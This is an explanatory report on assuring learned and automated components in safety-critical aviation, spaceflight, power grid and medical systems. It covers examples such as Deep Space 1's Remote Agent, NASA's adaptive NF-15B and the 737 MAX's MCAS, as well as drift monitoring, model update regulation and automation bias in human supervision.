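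Grid operators are cautious about topology control. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that they make minimal use of it. The paper describes GridOptions, a tool from the grid operator TenneT that suggests switching strategies, and reports that even simple strategies could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026), from a project with all four German transmission operators, finds that people often still handle topology measures manually, which limits the measures' scope and quality. Planners at two European operators are testing the optimiser in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), which uses evolutionary search rather than a learned policy.

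Germany spent €2.9 billion on managing grid congestion in 2024, so the financial incentive to use learned controllers is large. But an operator who accepts a controller's recommendation is accountable for it. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) accepts that learned controllers do well on benchmarks and treats making their recommendations auditable as a separate problem.

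A table of plans verified in advance may be a practical compromise. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) starts from a set of permitted topologies and finds every plan for the next day that no other plan beats on all objectives. The plans respect limits on switching and keep the lines within their thermal limits if any single element fails. An operator or a learned component could choose among them. The guarantee holds only for a simplified power-flow model, so someone must still check the chosen plan with the full equations.

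Frequent switching also wears out equipment. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, put the life of a circuit breaker at tens of thousands of operations. A policy that switched the same breaker every five minutes, the usual time step in these simulations, would operate it about 105,000 times a year.

### Spacecraft, and the deadlock on Deep Space 1

Spacecraft usually have more time than aircraft to respond to a fault, and often have a safe state to wait in. *Space AI* (2025) describes the normal recovery in orbit as isolating the suspect part, switching to a known-safe mode and keeping essential functions running until engineers on the ground have looked at the problem. It says learned policies can propose recovery strategies in simulation, but operators need verification, fallbacks and clear limits on authority before using them.

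There is little evidence to support going further. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, reviewed 203 papers and found that most validation still takes place in simulation. Some of the methods limit constraint violations only on average. As Lu and colleagues point out, this doesn't prevent a violation on an individual trajectory, which matters because an operator may have only one spacecraft.

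The most instructive flight example dates from May 1999, when NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe testing new technology. Remote Agent reasoned with explicit models that engineers had written, and used no machine learning. One part planned activities, another carried out the plan, and a third diagnosed faults by comparing the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of its components. Engineers simulated several failures. When one simulation made a thruster appear to be stuck off, Remote Agent detected the fault and switched to a different set of thrusters, SpaceDaily reported.

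The experiment began on 17 May and ran for nearly a day. At 7 a.m. California time on 18 May, the team found that Remote Agent had not sent the expected command to shut down the ion engine. According to SpaceDaily, parts of the program were still running, but the part that issues commands had stopped. The spacecraft was safe.

The cause was a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for something that will never happen. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* traces it to a timing error while two parts of the program exchanged information. In a typical error of this kind, one part checks for a message and finds none, the message arrives, and the part then starts waiting for it. Testers can easily miss this error because it occurs only when the events happen in exactly that order.

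NASA had looked for such errors with a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified model of the software. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that the model checker found five errors early in development, and that the developers agreed testing would not have found them. The deadlock in flight came from an error identical to one of the five, but in a part of the program that the analysis had not covered. Once the team understood the problem, Remote Agent flew the spacecraft for another six hours and met the experiment's remaining objectives.

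Remote Agent's diagnoses were correct, but the ordinary software around them failed. A learned switching component needs similar software to pass messages and start actions, so evidence about the component alone would be incomplete. The flight could also tolerate delay, because an ion engine that runs a few hours too long does little harm, but an airliner can't wait overnight for its essential busbar to be restored.

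### NASA's adaptive F-15

The best flight evidence for adjusting control laws within limits comes from NASA's NF-15B, the modified fighter in which a neural network helped the pilot and kept learning in flight. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes 2006 tests with two kinds of simulated failure. In one, the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, moved in a way that made the aircraft less stable. In the other, the left half of the movable tailplane jammed.

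The conventional part of the controller calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot and moved the control surfaces to match. The network added a correction $U$ based on inputs $B$, such as the pilot's commands and the aircraft's motion:

$$U = W^{\mathsf T} B, \qquad \dot{W} = -G\,(Z B + L\,|Z|\,W)$$

$\dot{W}$ is the rate at which the weights $W$ change. The learning signal $Z$ grows with the difference between the desired and actual response, $G$ sets the speed of learning, and the term with $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero. The network needed no information about what had failed. Engineers added a dead zone, a range of small errors in which learning stopped, to keep the network from reacting to the normal errors of a healthy aircraft.

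#### Limits on the network's authority

The network ran on a single computer with no backup, while the main control laws ran on four redundant channels. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, were most worried that the network would suddenly command a large, sustained movement of a control surface. They limited it in several ways:

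- The weights could not exceed set values.
- The system returned to the conventional laws if the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, altitudes, angles and accelerations.
- A "floating limiter" put a moving window around the network's command. Small, fast corrections passed freely, but a command could move far in one direction only slowly. If it pressed against the edge of the window for more than 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, the system disengaged.

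The floating limiter was necessary because a fixed limit on acceleration acted too late. In a simulated pitch failure, the fixed limit disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g.

Its settings depended on which failure the engineers had chosen to simulate and how severe it was. That was reasonable for a flight test, but a real aircraft wouldn't have the right settings for damage nobody had listed.

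#### What happened in flight

Adaptation clearly helped with the canard failure. Bosworth measured the phase margin, the extra lag, as an angle, that the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. A more negative setting means a more severe failure.

| Canard setting | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 41° | 47° |
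| −1.25 | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 17° | 46° |

However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the −1.50 setting, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed commands more closely, but the control loop became more aggressive, which could eventually have set off vibrations in the structure.

In tests with a jammed tailplane, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that the pitch response generally improved. However, one pilot experienced pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make the motion worse. A larger change in one of the network's weights would have restored a normal roll response. That weight barely changed because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which the engineers had chosen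 to protect a healthy aircraft.

The team then redesigned the network with different inputs, a simpler set of dead zones and slower learning during violent manoeuvres. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, gives average pilot ratings for precise formation flying with the jammed tailplane. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the aircraft scored 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the redesigned one.

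The redesign looks like a real improvement, since tracking errors fell too, but the ratings came from very few flights and the pilots were also adapting. With the network switched off both times, one pilot gave the jammed aircraft a 5 for precise flying on the first attempt and a 3 on a later flight. That change is as large as the difference between the two networks' ratings.

The floating limiter disengaged the system a few times. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* attributes all the safety disengagements to very aggressive flying. The limiter therefore never had to stop a runaway network in flight, and the evidence that it could comes from simulation. Pilots may also fly aggressively just after real damage, when losing the adaptation would do the most harm.

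Switching back to the conventional control laws was easy because the failures were simulated, so the pilot got back an undamaged aircraft. Even so, the team ruled out more severe tailplane failures because the jolt from switching back would have been too large. After real damage, the conventional laws might be unable to control the aircraft.

The design had a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. The proof didn't prevent the oscillations, because a bounded error can still be too large for a pilot to handle. Bomben and colleagues admit that the system needed a lot of tuning, which they say contradicts the promise of robustness to unforeseen failures. The tests showed that a network can compensate for failures its designers had practised on, but they showed much less about how it would handle other failures.

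Adaptation without such limits has even less support. In 1967 an X-15 research aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, after a controller that adjusted its own sensitivity began to oscillate. Burken and colleagues link a decline in adaptive control research to that crash. The more recent controller that relearned its model after a rudder jammed did so only in simulation.

### The 737 MAX and repeated action

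The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. MCAS, the automatic trim system involved, contained no AI. It tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high, and it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

On the first of the two flights, Lion Air 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation. When the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS activated again five seconds after they released the switch, because the false reading was still there. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

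MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX limited how far each activation could move the tail, but not the total movement. Boeing had also classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, expecting pilots to counter it. That was plausible for one activation, but not for repeated activations while other warnings were sounding. The revised system compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and can't move the tail further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

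A learned switching component could repeat a wrong action after the crew has reversed it. Suppose a false current reading leads it to disconnect a healthy generator. The crew reconnects the generator, but the reading is unchanged, so the component disconnects it again. Better training wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the network may be responding correctly to the input it receives. Conventional code should count the component's actions and block further ones after the crew has reversed one. The crew may be wrong, though, and the generator may really be failing, so a separate overcurrent relay should still be able to disconnect it.

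### When doing nothing is also dangerous

The argument for learned reconfiguration is strongest when no table covers the failure and the aircraft will probably crash without help. In 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and destroyed all three hydraulic systems. The designers had considered losing all three so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. Bomben and colleagues note that saving a badly damaged aircraft has usually taken great skill and luck from the pilots, and they hope adaptive control can reduce the need for both.

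Illustrative numbers show what such a system would have to achieve. Suppose that failures outside every table occur once in 10 million flight hours, that 80% of them cause a crash without a learned component, and that 40% do with one. The component then prevents

$$10^{-7} \times (0.8 - 0.4) = 4 \times 10^{-8}$$

crashes per flight hour. Suppose also that it sometimes activates on a healthy aircraft, and that one such activation in 100 causes a crash. At one wrong activation per million hours, it causes $10^{-8}$ crashes per flight hour. It would prevent four crashes for every one it caused, and still exceed the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures tenfold.

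A regulator would have good reason to hesitate, because the 40% is largely a guess. Tests can measure wrong activations on a healthy aircraft, but nobody can sample failures nobody has thought of. Developers could get a better estimate by having an independent team invent failures and keep them secret until the design is finished. The F-15 programme's results can't provide such an estimate, because it tuned its network on the kinds of failure it then tested.

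Designers can make wrong activations rare by keeping the component inactive until the pilots have lost normal control and switch it on. A wrong action would also do less harm then, because the aircraft would already be in danger. The crew of Flight 232 had 44 minutes to press a switch. A pilot whose aircraft rolls over two seconds after losing part of a wing would not have time, so a component for that case would have to activate itself.

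## How is assurance kept up in service, and what can human supervision add?

Learned components need checks in service because the aircraft changes while a frozen model does not. Operators can quickly spot a change in a component's inputs or a rise in false alarms, but a decline in its ability to recognise rare faults can go unnoticed for years. An updated model that is better on average may also fail on cases the old one handled. A human supervisor can catch some of these errors, given enough time, information from another source and the skill to judge when the model is wrong.

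### How approval goes out of date

The evidence for a model describes the aircraft as they were when developers collected the data. Since then, electrical current sensors have aged and started to read slightly high. A workshop has replaced a worn generator with one from another supplier, and an airline has moved its aircraft from short flights in northern Europe to long ones in the Gulf. Each of these changes can take the model outside the conditions its test data represented, even though the model itself is the same.

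*Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* describes a study by Subasri and colleagues that measured this effect in 143,049 inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals. Changes in the type of hospital, the patients, the source of admissions and the laboratory tests made a model's predictions noticeably worse. Retraining the model when drift appeared restored its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The reported AUC gain of 0.44 is hard to believe as it stands, because the whole range from random guessing to perfect prediction is only 0.5. The figure may be in percentage points, which would make the gain tiny.

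Maintenance also changes the data, and the detector prompts some of that maintenance. When it flags a generator early, engineers replace the generator, so nobody records the later stages of the fault. A detector retrained only on recent data may then lose the ability to recognise an advanced fault. The labels are also incomplete if engineers inspect only flagged generators. They never find the faults the detector missed, so its measured detection rate is 100% even if it misses half of all faults.

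Developers can avoid the first problem by keeping old recordings in the training set. The second requires inspections of unflagged generators, which rarely find anything. Suppose 3 of the 2,000 generators in the illustrative fleet have developing faults that the detector has missed. If engineers open 100 randomly chosen unflagged generators, they have a 14% chance of finding at least one of them. Examining generators that workshops are already overhauling makes more sense.

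### What drift monitoring can notice

Drift monitoring compares a component's inputs and outputs in service with those seen during development. It works well for anything that happens often. Suppose ageing sensors shift the average ripple reading by a fifth of the readings' normal standard deviation. About 560 independent readings are enough to detect this with 95% probability, at a false-alert rate of one in 1,000. The fleet flies about 8,200 hours a day, so at one reading per flight hour it collects that many in under two hours. Even if only one reading in 100 added new information, a week would be enough.

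A change in what failing generators look like is much harder to see. The readings from the whole fleet follow the distribution

$$p(x) = (1-\pi)\,h(x) + \pi f(x)$$

where $h$ describes healthy generators, $f$ describes failing ones, and $\pi$ is the share of readings that come from failing ones. If a generator fails once in 100,000 hours and shows symptoms for an hour beforehand, $\pi$ is about $10^{-5}$. Suppose a new type of bearing fails in a completely different way, so that $f$ changes beyond recognition. The probability of any set of readings still changes by at most $10^{-5}$, and a monitor that watches the inputs has almost nothing to notice.

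The direct method is to count missed failures. The fleet has about 30 generator failures a year, and a detector with a 99% detection rate misses 0.3 of them on average. The monitoring rule in the table raises an alert if the detector misses two or more of the 30.

| True detection rate | Missed failures per year, on average | Chance of an alert within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, as approved | 0.3 | 4% |
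| 95% | 1.5 | 45% |
| 90% | 3 | 82% |
| 80% | 6 | 99% |

A detector that misses five times as many failures as it should therefore has a better than even chance of getting through the year without an alert. An airline with 100 aircraft would need ten years to collect the same evidence. The figures in the table also hold only if someone eventually finds every missed failure and attributes it correctly.

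False alarms are much easier to count than missed faults. The fleet has about 30 a day, so if the number doubles, the airline will know within days. This difference can lead engineers to set the detector's threshold too high. They raise it to reduce false alarms when crews complain, and the extra missed faults show up much later, if at all.

Engineers can partly check a detector's detection rate without waiting for failures by adding the signal from a recorded failure to recent healthy readings and seeing whether the detector still recognises it. This test would expose a detector whose sensors have become less sensitive, but it would not show whether the detector can recognise a new kind of failure.

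Regulators have said more about the need for monitoring than about how good it must be. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's Guillaume Soudain expected an AI-based traffic detection system to be a candidate for certification in early 2026 and to undergo continuous safety assessment once in service. The FAA is mainly concerned about models that keep learning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that such a model may "adapt in a manner that degrades performance", for example by learning from anomalous or inaccurate information.

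*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), from the University of the Witwatersrand, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. A useful rule would specify the smallest fall in the detection rate that monitoring must pick up, and how soon.

Waiting for incident reports is not enough. *AEGIS*, a paper on adaptive medical AI, points out that the US database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in a device's performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. An airline's incident reports probably have the same gap, since a fault that the learned system misses may never count as an incident if a relay or a routine inspection catches it.

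### A better model that loses a case

When monitoring finds a problem, the usual remedy is to retrain the model. Suppose the old detector recognises 950 of 1,000 recorded faults and the retrained one recognises 970. The retrained detector could have gained 50 faults that the old one missed and lost 30 that the old one recognised. If those 30 are all short circuits, it is worse at recognising the faults that matter most.

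*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such losses negative flips and measures them with the negative flip rate:

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{\text{cases that only the old version gets right}}{\text{all cases}} = \frac{30}{1{,}000} = 3\%$$

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that updating models caused negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, throughout a standard set of language tasks. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that simply retraining on an enlarged dataset causes many of them. Its method interpolates between the old and retrained weights, aiming for fewer negative flips at the same overall accuracy.

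Developers therefore need a regression set, a fixed collection of cases on which they compare both versions. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* suggests that it can consist of critical use cases. For the airliner's detector, it would contain every recorded generator failure and the dead generator that the small network missed. A negative flip on a critical case should block the update, even if average performance improves. The set also needs to be large. By the $3/p$ rule, a manufacturer needs about 300 independent faults without a negative flip to show with 95% confidence that the new version loses fewer than 1% of faults. The illustrative fleet would take ten years to produce that many.

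### Three ways to update

A manufacturer can submit each new version for approval, agree with the regulator in advance on how it will make and test changes, or let the model update itself.

| Route | Who accepts a change before it takes effect | Regression evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-approval | The regulator, for each version | Results for the new version, compared with the old one | A known fault stays in service while the review goes on |
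| Plan agreed in advance | The manufacturer, under criteria that the regulator has approved | Tests fixed in the plan, against the original and the latest version | The plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw |
| Online learning | Software, or nobody | Evidence about the learning process, and an automatic test of every update | No fixed version exists for people to examine beforehand |

The most developed plans of this kind are in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally judged a device at one point in time and generally required another submission for later changes, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), a manufacturer can instead submit a plan for later changes. In it, the manufacturer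 describes each change, sets out how it will collect data and how it will retrain, test and install the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

One of the FDA's invented examples closely resembles the generator detector. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's vital signs become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real events it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. The retrained version meets this condition and can go into service. A later version can also predict instability before it starts, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission.

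The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one, to prevent a slow decline. If each update were compared only with the version before and could lose 2 percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could lose 10 points and all pass. The manufacturer also has to keep test data separate from training data, record any failed test, and leave out a change that fails for reasons it can't resolve. These rules matter because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, ten such versions, tested independently, have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass.

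*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. The software, Fibresolve, analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the first version remains as a fallback when these data are missing. The team, which includes the manufacturer's staff, ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients.

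| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 83 patients with the disease | 34 | 37 |
| Correct among 217 patients without it | 188 | 191 |

The versions gave the same answer for 290 patients, so the net gain of six correct answers must come from eight improvements and two negative flips. The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse on either group, and the new version passed easily. That margin may be acceptable for software that assists a specialist who has other evidence. For a generator detector with a 99% detection rate, it would allow 11 times as many missed faults.

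Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers who did the study concluded that unidentified barriers remain. The plans would still suit aviation, where EASA's draft rules already treat a retrained model as a controlled change. Their main advantage is that the regulator and the manufacturer agree on what counts as a pass before either has seen the results.

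The FDA will also consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. An automatic test before each update makes online learning more like a series of frozen models, but frequent updates give harmful ones more chances to pass the test. If a detector updates itself daily, one update in 20 is harmful, and the test passes one harmful update in 20, about 0.9 harmful updates a year go into service.

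The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning a device to an earlier version. Having such criteria is sensible, but the earlier version isn't always safe. If the manufacturer retrained the generator detector because airlines had fitted different sensors, the old version may not work with the new sensors.

### When a human check is independent

A person who supervises a learned component acts as a kind of run-time guard, so the problem of common causes applies to human supervision too. A pilot who sees only the detector's caption can't tell a correct warning from a wrong one. To check the warning independently, the pilot needs information the detector didn't use, time to look at it, and the skill to reach a different conclusion.

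| Task in the airliner example | Time | Other information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer reviews signs of bearing wear | Days | An oil sample, or the opened generator | Regular practice |
| The crew reviews a proposal to shed loads | About a minute | Generator gauges, if they use separate sensors | Occasional practice in a simulator |
| The crew reviews a switching action due in 100 milliseconds | None | None that they could use in time | Makes no difference |

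Only the engineer clearly meets all three conditions. EASA similarly asks applicants whether the role they expect of a person is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with US Army cadets at West Point. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Rejecting correct advice from a warning system is also dangerous, because a crew that dismisses a correct warning gets no protection from it.

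The experiment tested only whether people act on wrong advice. People may also overlook a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. The study is old and its participants were novices, but it tested the situation in which a pilot is supposed to back up a detector.

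The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Crews may likewise correct fewer mistakes if they can accept a load-shedding plan with one button but must enter an alternative load by load.

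Some published evidence may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence, or none.

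Experts can also be misled by automated advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The task was familiar to them, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

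Experience therefore helps, but not enough for a designer to rely on it. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites one experiment in which people relied more on automation when they had little time and another in which they relied on it less. Designers can't assume either result for a cockpit, so they need to test the actual task with real crews.

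### Alarm fatigue

People also stop responding to a system that is often wrong. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive care beds in 31 days. Experts checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. The study shows the heavy load on nurses, but it didn't measure how many real alarms they ignored as a result.

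An earlier laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) directly measured how people responded to alarms while working on another task. Participants were told how often the alarms were true, and most responded to roughly that share of them. Pilots have more training and more at stake than laboratory volunteers, but the result suggests that a crew could respond in the same way to the illustrative detector, whose alarms are real only once in 365 times. The crew would then ignore nearly every real failure.

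### Is advice low-risk because a person decides?

Manufacturers may argue that a component needs less assurance if it only advises. Suppose that the detector wrongly advises the crew to switch off a healthy generator once in a million flight hours, in circumstances where doing so would be hazardous. If crews reject 99 out of 100 such recommendations, the hazardous outcome has a probability of

$$10^{-6} \times 0.01 = 10^{-8}$$

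per flight hour, well within the limit of $10^{-7}$. But if crews were wrong as often as the most experienced radiologists with bad advice, about 54% of the time, the figure would be $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$, more than five times the limit. The detector is identical in both cases. Advice is low-risk only if the manufacturer can show that people reject enough of the wrong recommendations, in this case at least nine out of ten.

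### Where people and learned aids do better together

People and learned aids can still work well together. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig and colleagues (2022) simulated an arrangement in which an AI system decided the scans it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist. The system alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but the combination was more accurate than either. Compared with the radiologist alone, it raised the share of cancers detected by 2.6 percentage points and the share of healthy women correctly cleared by 1.0 point.

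Sweden's MASAI trial supports the use of such aids in practice. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two radiologists. False positives barely rose, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the AI and radiologists together do better than either would separately.

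Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This is a problem for supervision, because designers want to hand over a task when the machine is better at it, and that is when a person's corrections are most likely to make the result worse.

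The breast-screening results also depend on radiologists who can still read a scan without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, but a loss of skill would explain the result.

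Airlines can use their existing simulators to keep crews in practice and measure how well they supervise. An instructor can insert wrong recommendations among correct ones without warning and count how many the crew accepts. By the $3/p$ rule, rejecting every wrong recommendation in 300 independent trials would support the 99% rejection rate in the calculation above, and doing so in 30 would support the minimum of nine out of ten. Most of the recommendations should be correct, because crews who know they are being tested with wrong advice will be more suspicious than they are on an ordinary night flight.
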